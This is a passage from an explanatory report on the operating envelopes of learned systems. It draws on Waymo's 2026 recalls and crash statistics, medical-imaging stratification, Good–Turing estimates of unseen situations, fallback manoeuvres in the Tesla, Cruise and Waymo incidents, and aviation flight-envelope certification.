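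Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics find the comparison too easy because the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, and that they say much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses this criticism. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, which typically have better safety features. The drivers of recent cars could still be tired or drunk, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful person in a new car.

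Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different criticism in the same article, that totals of this kind can play down unusual cases. The size of the random variation supports his point. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, and chance alone could move that number by about 27 either way. A fault that caused one injury crash every 20 million miles would have added about 14, too few to stand out in the total. An engineer reading the individual reports might well spot it, particularly if the crashes were alike.

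The comparisons also cover only part of the approved envelope. Waymo limits its crash rates to surface streets because it has driven too few miles on freeways to test them separately, and none of the cities in its data has much snow. So the 82% reduction in injury crashes does not measure how the cars behave in freeway construction zones, where California's DMV found the problem that led to its ban.

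## Why limits on a learned model's inputs leave it facing new situations

Waymo's approved ODD listed "freeways" as a single entry, which covered both open roads in light traffic and roads where workers had closed a lane with cones. The cars handled the open roads much better. Any envelope written in words has entries like this that cover a very large number of situations, and a learned model may not handle them all equally well.

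### What the model receives

An engineer might limit a car to "local roads, daylight, light rain", but the car's cameras supply numbers. A colour image of a million pixels has three million values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than seven million digits.

A chat assistant receives tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens. A developer who tested a billion messages a second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them.

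Most of those strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain. A better objection is that testers have never needed to try every input. Suppose a conventional program contains a line that stops the taxi when rain reaches 2.5 mm an hour. An engineer can read the line, see that the program treats 1.0 mm and 1.1 mm alike, test just below and just above the limit, and infer how the program handles other rainfall rates.

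A learned model has no such line to read. Its internal values determine which images make the car brake, but the car can brake on some images of "light rain" and not others, or respond to something the ODD doesn't specify. In Hildebrandt and colleagues' study, for example, the three versions of openpilot agreed on some images inside the written ODD and disagreed sharply on others.

Permitting fewer conditions reduces the number of possible inputs, but a learned model will still face new situations. If an employer restricted a chat assistant to questions about the company's holiday policy, employees would still ask about leave that spans a move to another country, or paste in a manager's email and ask whether it amounts to a refusal.

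### When the input is the same and the situation isn't

A second weakness of limits on inputs is that the same input can call for different answers in different situations, which would remain true even if a developer could test every input. For example, two people might ask a chat assistant, in the same words, whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. One is a healthy adult, and the other takes a blood thinner but doesn't mention it. The model can't tell them apart, so an answer that suits the first person could contribute to serious bleeding in the second.

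No rule about permitted messages can admit one of these and exclude the other. The developer has to either get more information into the input, for example by having the assistant ask about other medicines, or choose an answer that is safe for both people. Self-driving cars have the same problem when something important is out of view.

### The convex hull and its limits

If words describe the inputs too loosely, a developer might try to define the limit mathematically, as the region the training data covers. One candidate is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For pins stuck in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model is said to interpolate on inputs inside the hull and extrapolate on inputs outside it.

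*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new inputs to modern models almost never fall inside the convex hull of their training data. A simple calculation shows why. With 1,000 training images, each made up of 1,000 independent values, a new image can be inside the hull only if each of its values lies between the smallest and largest found at that position in training. The chance of this for one value is 999/1,001, because the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 and must not be the lowest or highest. For all 1,000 values, the chance is (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The hull is much smaller than the box these ranges define, so the chance of falling inside it is much lower.

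Balestriero and colleagues used an older theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. If *d*, the number of values per point, is large and there are fewer than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points, a new point almost certainly lands outside their hull. At 100 values per point, 10 trillion training points would not be enough. Pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so the researchers also checked standard image collections. The share of new images inside the hull fell towards zero as they considered more pixels. They found a similar result for the internal representations that trained networks compute from images.

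Image classifiers label most new images correctly even though nearly all of those images fall outside the convex hull of the training data, so being outside the hull is a poor sign of danger. Balestriero and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and offered their result as a reason to stop using the hull to explain why models perform well on new data.

Being inside the hull doesn't show that an input is safe either. The average of two training photographs, one of an empty road and one of a pedestrian, is inside the hull by definition, but it shows a half-transparent person whom no camera has recorded. A situation is novel if it differs from the training data in a way that could change the system's behaviour, and distance from the hull doesn't measure that. Training on more varied data may make fewer situations novel in this sense, even if all of them stay outside the hull. The result does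 rule out using the hull of the training images as a convenient input limit, because a car confined to it could not operate.

### Groups hidden inside one description

Medical imaging researchers measured early on how much a model's performance can vary within a single permitted use. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon, Carneiro and Ré, 2020) examined a model trained to find pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray, and many of the patients in the test images had already received one.

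The researchers scored the model by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random X-ray without one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Test images of collapsed lungs | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The model ranked the pair wrongly 6% of the time when there was a drain and 23% of the time when there wasn't. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since somebody has already found the collapsed lung in the others. An intended use stated as "chest X-ray" would have permitted both groups, and the overall score would have been the evidence for it. The difference appeared only after somebody looked through the images and labeled the drains.

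That model belongs to an older generation, which learned from a fixed list of labels. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested newer, more general models, which learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Across five datasets from several parts of the world, the models missed disease more often in some groups of patients than in others, and the gaps were larger than those for radiologists. The models missed disease even more often in groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women.

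So the effect has persisted despite a change in how the models learn. The problem was also easier here than it would be with attributes that nobody has thought of and so nobody records, because sex and race were already in the patients' records and the researchers knew to look.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A tester can estimate how often unseen kinds of situation will turn up without being able to list them. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking codes during the war. Suppose a company sorts *N* records of driving into kinds of situation, and *n*₁ of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next record will be of an unseen kind is

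*n*₁ ÷ *N*

We can see why by removing one record at random and treating it as the next to arrive. No other record of its kind remains if it was the only one, and the chance of picking such a record is *n*₁/*N*.

If kind *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that the next record is of an unseen kind is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*N* over all kinds. The average value of *n*₁/*N* is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*N*−1) over all kinds, so *n*₁/*N* slightly overestimates that chance on average, by no more than 1/*N*.

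Suppose a company has 1,000,000 records of situations, and 2,000 kinds of situation appear only once. The estimated chance that the next situation is of an unseen kind is then 0.2%. Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week in spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. At 0.2%, a fleet making 500,000 trips a week would meet an unseen kind about 1,000 times a week if each trip involved one situation, or about 10,000 times if each involved ten.

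Most of those encounters would end well. If one in a thousand went badly, the fleet that has 1,000 of them a week would have about one bad outcome a week from situations that aren't in its records. Like the failure-rate bound in the previous section, this estimate holds only while the mix of driving stays the same.

The unseen share also falls slowly when there are many rare kinds. If the *k*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², the unseen share shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. Cutting it from 0.2% to 0.02% would then require 100 million records, which this fleet would take nearly four years to collect.

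The estimate depends most on what the company counts as a kind, and the same million records can give an estimate of zero or 100%. If the company sorts its records by five types of road and six types of weather, there are only 30 kinds, all of them will have appeared many times, and the estimate is zero. If it treats every camera image as its own kind, each kind appears only once and the estimate is 100%.

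The useful definition is somewhere between the two and would group situations together only if the system handles them the same way. Nobody knows that grouping in advance for a learned model. When an incident shows that a category was too broad, a company can revise it, which will usually raise the estimate. A low estimate from coarse categories is therefore weak evidence that little of ISO 21448's unknown unsafe area is left.

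### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo filed at least four recalls in 2026 over road situations that its cars handled badly. The company owns the whole fleet, so it has no other owners to notify, and a recall means changing the software or operating limits. Its approved ODD for California is public but doesn't govern driving in Texas or Arizona, where some of the incidents happened.

| Recall | Vehicles | Inside the ODD? | First remedy |
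|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Apparently yes, in Texas | Narrower envelope |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Yes in California, apparently yes in Arizona | Narrower envelope, then new software |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Yes in California | Narrower envelope |
| Police hand signals | 4,488 | Probably | New software |

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* places the incident in San Antonio. Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty Waymo car had ended up in high water on 4 April.

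Waymo doesn't mention an ODD in the filing, but it described its interim remedy as a change to the "approved scope of operation" that excluded additional conditions with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. The conditions it excluded on 20 April must have been within the scope before then. Waymo enforced the new limits through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed.

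Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 entries into closed construction zones on freeways. One occurred on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June, and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

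Waymo's California ODD at the time, reproduced in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the CPUC, permitted freeways and did not exclude roadworks. Approaching a closed lane and staying out of it is part of driving on a freeway, so the seven Bay Area cases began inside the ODD. The evidence for Phoenix is only indirect, but Waymo first responded by restricting freeway driving, so freeways had presumably been inside the ODD there too.

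The June software didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. One of the incidents behind California's freeway ban involved police rather than cones. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in this manoeuvre a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, usually to clear a space for work further ahead. Waymo stopped all freeway trips in the United States and on 19 November filed a recall over the closed-lane problem, but it had no permanent remedy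 yet.

Waymo filed the recall over hand signals on the same day. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it, which happened on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 6 November, almost two weeks before the filing, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

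AutoSpies gives no location for the crash, so we can't tell which state's approval applied. California's ODD included all city streets and didn't exclude junctions under police control. In a company post on remote assistance, Waymo (2024) had listed obeying a crossing guard among the "common scenarios" its cars could navigate. The crash illustrates how the same input can come from two situations. Once traffic had hidden the officer, the current view may have looked much like that of any clear junction. The order to stop still applied, but the car could account for it only by retaining information from a few seconds earlier.

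The four recalls involved familiar situations. Every experienced driver has met floods, roadworks and police officers, and a list of situations in those general terms would have included them all. The problems came from more specific conditions, such as deep water on a faster road, or an officer who disappears from view after giving an order. Construction zones were a known problem by May because six cars had entered them in April, but the cars in Phoenix had passed closure signs at ramps, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones. A list with a single entry for construction zones would not have shown this difference.

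The recalls are stronger evidence that Waymo's cars failed inside their deployment envelope than that the situations were new to them. Waymo hasn't published its tests for these situations. It may have tested some of them and judged the results good enough, in which case it misjudged a known risk.

### Where input limits help

In three of the four cases, Waymo's first response was to narrow the envelope, with mixed results. The flood restrictions reached every affected car by 20 April, but CBS News reported that in May the company still paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Phil Koopman, the safety specialist quoted earlier, criticised such restrictions in June. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* lists floods, stopped school buses and construction zones as three problems for which Waymo made a quick fix, kept operating and then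 had further incidents. He concluded that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice", because a company can't expect to track every hazard as it arises.

His criticism fits some limits better than others. A company needs an accurate forecast for each street to keep cars away from roads that might flood, but only a map to keep them off freeways. While the freeway restriction holds, no driverless Waymo car can enter a freeway construction zone, whatever is wrong with the software, and the company doesn't have to understand the fault first. The restriction also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well.

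Limits also make the remaining situations easier to study, because the same amount of driving is spread over fewer of them. Suppose a shuttle makes 20 trips a day on a fixed route with 12 junctions. It passes each junction 7,300 times a year. A taxi that passes as many junctions a day in a city with 12,000 of them passes each one about seven times a year on average. The shuttle's engineers will soon know which junction floods and where the low sun blinds the camera. But an officer could still step into the road at one of the 12 junctions tomorrow and give a signal the shuttle has never encountered.

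Even then, a limit on the car's speed helps, although it restricts what the car does rather than the situations it encounters. At 25 mph a car has about 39% of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph ((25 ÷ 40)² ≈ 0.39), so a collision is likely to do less harm, even if nobody foresaw its cause.

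## Detecting the edge of the envelope and stopping safely

The invented city taxi may operate only while rain stays under 2.5 mm an hour. The taxi or its operator therefore has to measure the rain, compare the reading with the limit, and predict whether the rain will exceed it before the trip ends. If the rain is likely to exceed the limit, the car hands over to a human driver. With no driver on board, it begins a fallback, a manoeuvre that ends the trip safely in a minimal risk condition, usually with the car parked.

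The taxi detects heavy rain late because its limit applies to a five-minute average. If rain suddenly starts falling at 6 mm/h after dry weather, the average takes just over two minutes to reach the 2.5 mm/h limit (2.5 ÷ 6 × 5 ≈ 2.1). At 30 km/h, the taxi drives about a kilometre in rain more than twice as heavy as its limit before any alarm. A shorter average would detect heavy rain sooner but would also end trips for brief showers.

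Other exits are easy to foresee. The taxi's service stops at 22:00 and its map has a fixed edge, so the software can refuse a trip that would end at 22:10 or enter the port. Storms are harder to predict. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that before the San Francisco floods of 18 November 2026, Waymo had monitored the weather for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it suspended the service only after 11 a.m., when cars were already stuck.

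Atlanta's flood in May came with less warning. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that streets flooded before the authorities had sent a flash flood advisory, one of the inputs to its weather monitoring (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company did not answer a question about flooding from a burst water main. Weather forecasts don't cover that kind of flood, so the car's own sensors would have to recognise the water in the last few seconds.

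### Who notices, and how much time they have

At levels 1 and 2, the driver has to notice when the car is leaving its ODD. From level 3 upwards, the system does this. At level 4 the system also has to handle the exit, sometimes with advice from remote staff. Even a level 5 car, which has no ODD to leave, needs a fallback for a broken sensor.

At level 3, UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand, which is the system's request to take over. The system must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded after ten, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A severe fault can justify starting the manoeuvre sooner.

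For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car travels 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking (36.1² ÷ (2 × 4)). If the car holds its speed during the ten seconds, the demand must therefore come at least 524 m before the boundary. At the regulation's original top speed of 60 km/h, about 201 m was enough. A map can show the end of a motorway half a kilometre ahead, but a camera may not detect standing water at that distance. For unplanned events, the regulation requires the demand as soon as the system detects the problem.

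The UN rules of June 2026 distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, who takes over when asked, from those that don't. If a feature relies on one, the system must check that the user is ready before transferring control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a May proposal to amend the global regulation, used the familiar 4 m/s² for braking during a fallback.

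The rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot. China's new mandatory standard is stricter in one respect, because a level 3 car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre if its user fails to take over. GlobalAutoRegs gives July 2027 as the start date for new types.

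Manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach the required condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that they need not report one that reaches it in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place either, so a car that stopped across the entrance to a fire station could count as a successful fallback. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance requiring both kinds of feature to aim for a safe location after leaving the ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British list of open questions in September still included the definition of the condition and what a car must do after reaching it.

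### Missed exits and false alarms

No detector of standing water will be perfect, so engineers have to choose how readily it raises an alarm. Suppose the taxi company grows to 100,000 trips a day and one trip in 10,000 meets a flooded street. That makes ten real exits a day. The company can choose between two invented settings:

| Setting | Real exits caught | False alarms on other trips | Missed exits a day | Needless stops a day |
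|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.05% | 2 | 50 |

At the sensitive setting, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Each day, this setting prevents 1.9 more missed exits than the strict setting but causes 950 more needless stops. It is safer only if a missed exit does more than 500 times as much harm on average as a needless stop (950 ÷ 1.9). That may well be true if the car can turn into a side street and park, but it is less likely if the car halts in a traffic lane.

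The better setting also depends on the weather. If one in 100 trips during a storm encounters a flood, the sensitive setting prevents 190 missed exits but causes about 940 extra stops, and the break-even ratio falls from 500 to about 5. So the company should make the detector more sensitive in heavy rain, even though it will have the least data on how often floods occur in the worst storms.

A human check can remove many false alarms. The car waits while a staff member looks through its cameras and confirms whether it may proceed. This works well as long as the cars don't all need checking at once.

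### Tesla: no check on the type of road

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a level 2 driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla stated in the manual that Autopilot's steering feature was for limited-access roads, which have no cross traffic, but the car allowed the driver to use it on this one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and in 2017 recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died.

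The NTSB blamed the lorry drivers for failing to give way and the Tesla drivers for relying too much on the system. It also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot outside its intended conditions. Tesla had told investigators that ODD limits did not apply to a level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it.

Tesla's position fits the definition of level 2, but it relies on drivers to keep checking a system that makes checking feel unnecessary. Road type is one of the easiest limits to enforce, and a map would have shown that both roads were unsuitable before the driver switched Autopilot on. In December 2023, during an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, including when they used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways. The recall still did not restrict the feature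 to those highways.

### Cruise: the wrong manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a scrape with another vehicle, but after this collision the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

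The sensors had registered a collision, and the car had already stopped. The fallback then moved the car again, which was safe only if nobody was under it. The software had not established that, and the second movement caused harm.

### Waymo: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for this by designing its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the reply.

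Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the CPUC. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. If, for example, staff could answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrived, 50 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car would wait two and a half minutes. Waymo's filing reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car after the others. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

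Fortune reported that videos showed some cars stopped in the middle of intersections while drivers swerved around them. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately may not find the right order.

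Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In April 2026, at least a hundred taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu also stopped abruptly in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

### Waymo: stopping in water

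At least five Waymo cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets in November 2026, according to the mayor. Infobae described one that stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside, and remote staff took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described another that idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside.

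The clearest example is from the Atlanta flood six months earlier, when a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution was riding in a Waymo. The car got stuck in a flooded church car park while pulling over for safety, and an employee had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. On its third encounter with water, under a bridge, it took the deeper of two lanes and got stuck again.

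Leaving the road for the car park would have been sensible in most storms, but the storm that made driving unsafe had also flooded the car park.

### An envelope for the fallback

Each of these fallbacks depends on conditions of its own:

| Fallback | What it requires | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Following drivers can see the car and stop | On a blind bend, in rising water, on an emergency route |
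| Pull over | A clear path to a dry, empty space | With a person under the car, or with a flooded kerb |
| Drive on to a parking place | Working sensors and brakes, and a passable route | After a sensor fault, or when floods surround the car |
| Wait for remote advice | A connection and free staff | When many cars ask at once, or the network is down |

Standards cover parts of this. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) says in a note to its definition that the form of the condition depends heavily on the ODD. ISO (2024) provides control requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. It does not cover how the car detects that it needs to stop, so a car could pass the tests and still drive into a flood.

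The fallback's envelope also has to extend beyond the ODD. The city taxi is not allowed to carry passengers in heavy rain, but if heavy rain starts mid-trip, the taxi has to find a kerb and brake in it. Its maker therefore has to test the fallback in conditions where it does not plan to run a service.

Those tests may show that the ODD should be smaller. The taxi may be able to drive across a long bridge with fast traffic and no shoulder, but have nowhere safe to stop halfway. The company could exclude the bridge, or let the taxi start across only when the weather forecast and the taxi's condition make a stop unlikely. An agent moving a company's records may also have no safe point to stop partway through.

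Remote help also needs a limit, such as a cap on how many cars staff can assist at once. GlobalAutoRegs reports that British officials have suggested considering UN requirements for how a car must perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Such a requirement would make manufacturers plan for unanswered requests before putting large fleets on the road.

A company can avoid many of these problems by pausing service before trips begin. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo paused its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of the next storm, after several days of talks with the city. Cars at a depot don't have to find a dry kerb to stop at, but the pause also prevented every trip they could have completed safely.

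## How aviation certifies a flight envelope and widens it

An airliner in cruise can't stop and wait for advice, so regulators want most of the evidence about its envelope before it carries passengers. In the United States, the manufacturer gathers that evidence to obtain a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of one design. The procedure is in part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the airworthiness rules for large airliners are in part 25.

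The FAA normally holds the design to the version of part 25 in force on the date of the application. If the rules don't cover a feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then uses calculations, ground tests or flight tests to show that the design complies with each rule. The certificate covers the operating limitations as well as the design, and later changes to the design need approval.

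A robotaxi company can leave snow out of its ODD. An airliner manufacturer has less freedom, because part 25 prescribes a minimum envelope that includes hard manoeuvres and severe gusts.

### Speed, load and the limits in the manual

The structural part of the envelope is a diagram with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. The load factor, *n*, is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees.

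Lift grows with the square of speed, so the left edge of the diagram is a curve:

*n* = (*V* ÷ *V*ₛ)²

Here *V* is the airspeed and *V*ₛ is the speed below which the wings can't hold the aircraft up in level flight. If *V*ₛ is 120 knots, the wings can't produce a load factor of 2.5 until the aircraft reaches 190 knots. At lower speeds they stall first, meaning the airflow separates from them and lift falls. The top edge is at 2.5 or more for an airliner, and the bottom edge is at −1 over most of the speed range. The right edge is the design dive speed, which is higher than any speed permitted in service.

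An aircraft's structure must be strong enough at every combination of speed and load on or inside the edges of its manoeuvring envelope, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002). Engineers assess gusts separately. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter, notes that a vertical gust can load the aircraft more than manoeuvres do.

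The limit load is the greatest load expected in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent bending. Unless another rule specifies otherwise, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires engineers to multiply the limit load by a safety factor of 1.5, and the structure must carry the resulting load for three seconds without breaking. For example, a load factor of 2.5 becomes 3.75.

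In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke on a ground rig at about 1.45 times the limit load, 3% short of the required 1.5. Airbus had to strengthen the wing, but the small shortfall was also good evidence that its calculations were nearly right. The factor of 1.5 leaves room for such errors and for variation in materials. It dates from the 1930s and is based mainly on long experience rather than a calculated failure rate.

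Pilots must stay within limits narrower than those the aircraft's structure can survive. AOPA's *By The Book*, an article for private pilots, explains that a light aircraft's never-exceed speed may be at most 0.9 times its design dive speed. The limits are in the flight manual, which the FAA approves for a particular make and model. Federal rules prohibit operating a civil aircraft without complying with them, according to eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (2026). A pilot may break this rule in an emergency, but only as far as the emergency requires. A pilot who otherwise ignores a speed limit in the flight manual is breaking the law, whereas a Tesla driver who used Autopilot on the wrong kind of road was ignoring advice in a manual.

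### Moving outward in flight test

Before the first flight, engineers predict how the aircraft will behave from calculations, wind-tunnel tests and ground vibration tests. Test pilots start in the middle of the predicted envelope, at moderate speeds and altitudes. They hold a steady speed, disturb the aircraft in a set way and record its response. Engineers compare the measurements with the predictions before they clear the aircraft to fly at the next speed.

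Flutter, a vibration that feeds on the airflow and can tear off a wing or tail, shows why the comparison matters. Engineers track it through damping, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away. At zero damping the vibration continues, and below zero it grows. The figures here are invented:

| Speed (knots) | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 320 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
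| 340 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 360 | 2.5% | 1.9% |

At 360 knots the vibration still dies away, but now much more slowly than predicted, so the crew shouldn't fly at 380 knots until the engineers can explain the difference. Completing one step safely isn't enough to permit the next, because the measurements also have to agree with the prediction.

Test pilots fly the aircraft faster than airline pilots will be allowed to. One of part 25's methods for setting the speed margin is based on an upset in which the aircraft descends 7.5 degrees below its intended path for 20 seconds before the pilot pulls up. The design dive speed must allow for the speed gained. Calculations must also show that the aircraft is free of flutter at speeds up to 15% above the design dive speed.

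Regulators can also widen an envelope using evidence from service. Twin-engined airliners once had to stay within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. The FAA extended this to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988 for aircraft and airlines with good enough records. For the three-hour limit, part 21 now sets a target of no more than 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours across the world fleet. At that rate, one of the two engines stops about 4 times in 100,000 flight hours, and the other has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion. Both would therefore fail about 2.4 times in a billion flight hours. This assumes the failures are independent, but contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could stop both.

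### Why tests at selected points are enough

Flight tests cover a few of the possible combinations of speed, altitude, weight and load. Engineers can use physics to make claims about the rest, partly because it shows which quantities matter.

Loads from the air depend mainly on dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. At 35,000 feet the air is about 31% as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft at 450 knots there has about the same dynamic pressure as one at 250 knots at sea level. eCFR's *Design airspeeds* therefore uses equivalent airspeeds, which account for density. Engineers still have to correct for effects near the speed of sound, but they don't need a separate set of load tests for every altitude.

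Loads also usually change gradually. Suppose the stress in a wing spar can't rise or fall by more than *L* for each knot of speed. If tests at speeds *a* and *b* give stresses *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*), the stress anywhere between them is at most

(*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)) ÷ 2 + *L* × (*b* − *a*) ÷ 2

If the stress is 70% of the permitted maximum at 300 knots and 78% at 320 knots, and *L*, the most it can change per knot, is 0.5 percentage points, then the stress can't exceed 79% at any speed in between. Test pilots therefore don't need to fly at each of those speeds to show that the stress stays within the limit.

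The rules rely on this reasoning implicitly. The Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to validate their methods of calculating loads with in-flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. The tests support the method, and manufacturers then use it to calculate loads at points that nobody flew.

Airflow doesn't always change gradually. A wing can stall suddenly, shock waves form near the speed of sound, and damping can collapse within a few knots. Engineers know roughly where to expect these changes and can put more test points there. Their predictions can still be wrong, which is one reason they take small steps.

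### Whether a learned model offers anything similar

Most learned models are continuous in the mathematical sense, so a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the model's internal scores. But *L*, the limit on how many times larger the change in scores can be than the change in input, can be enormous. If each of a network's 50 layers can double a difference between two inputs, we know only that *L* is at most 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make image classifiers give the wrong label.

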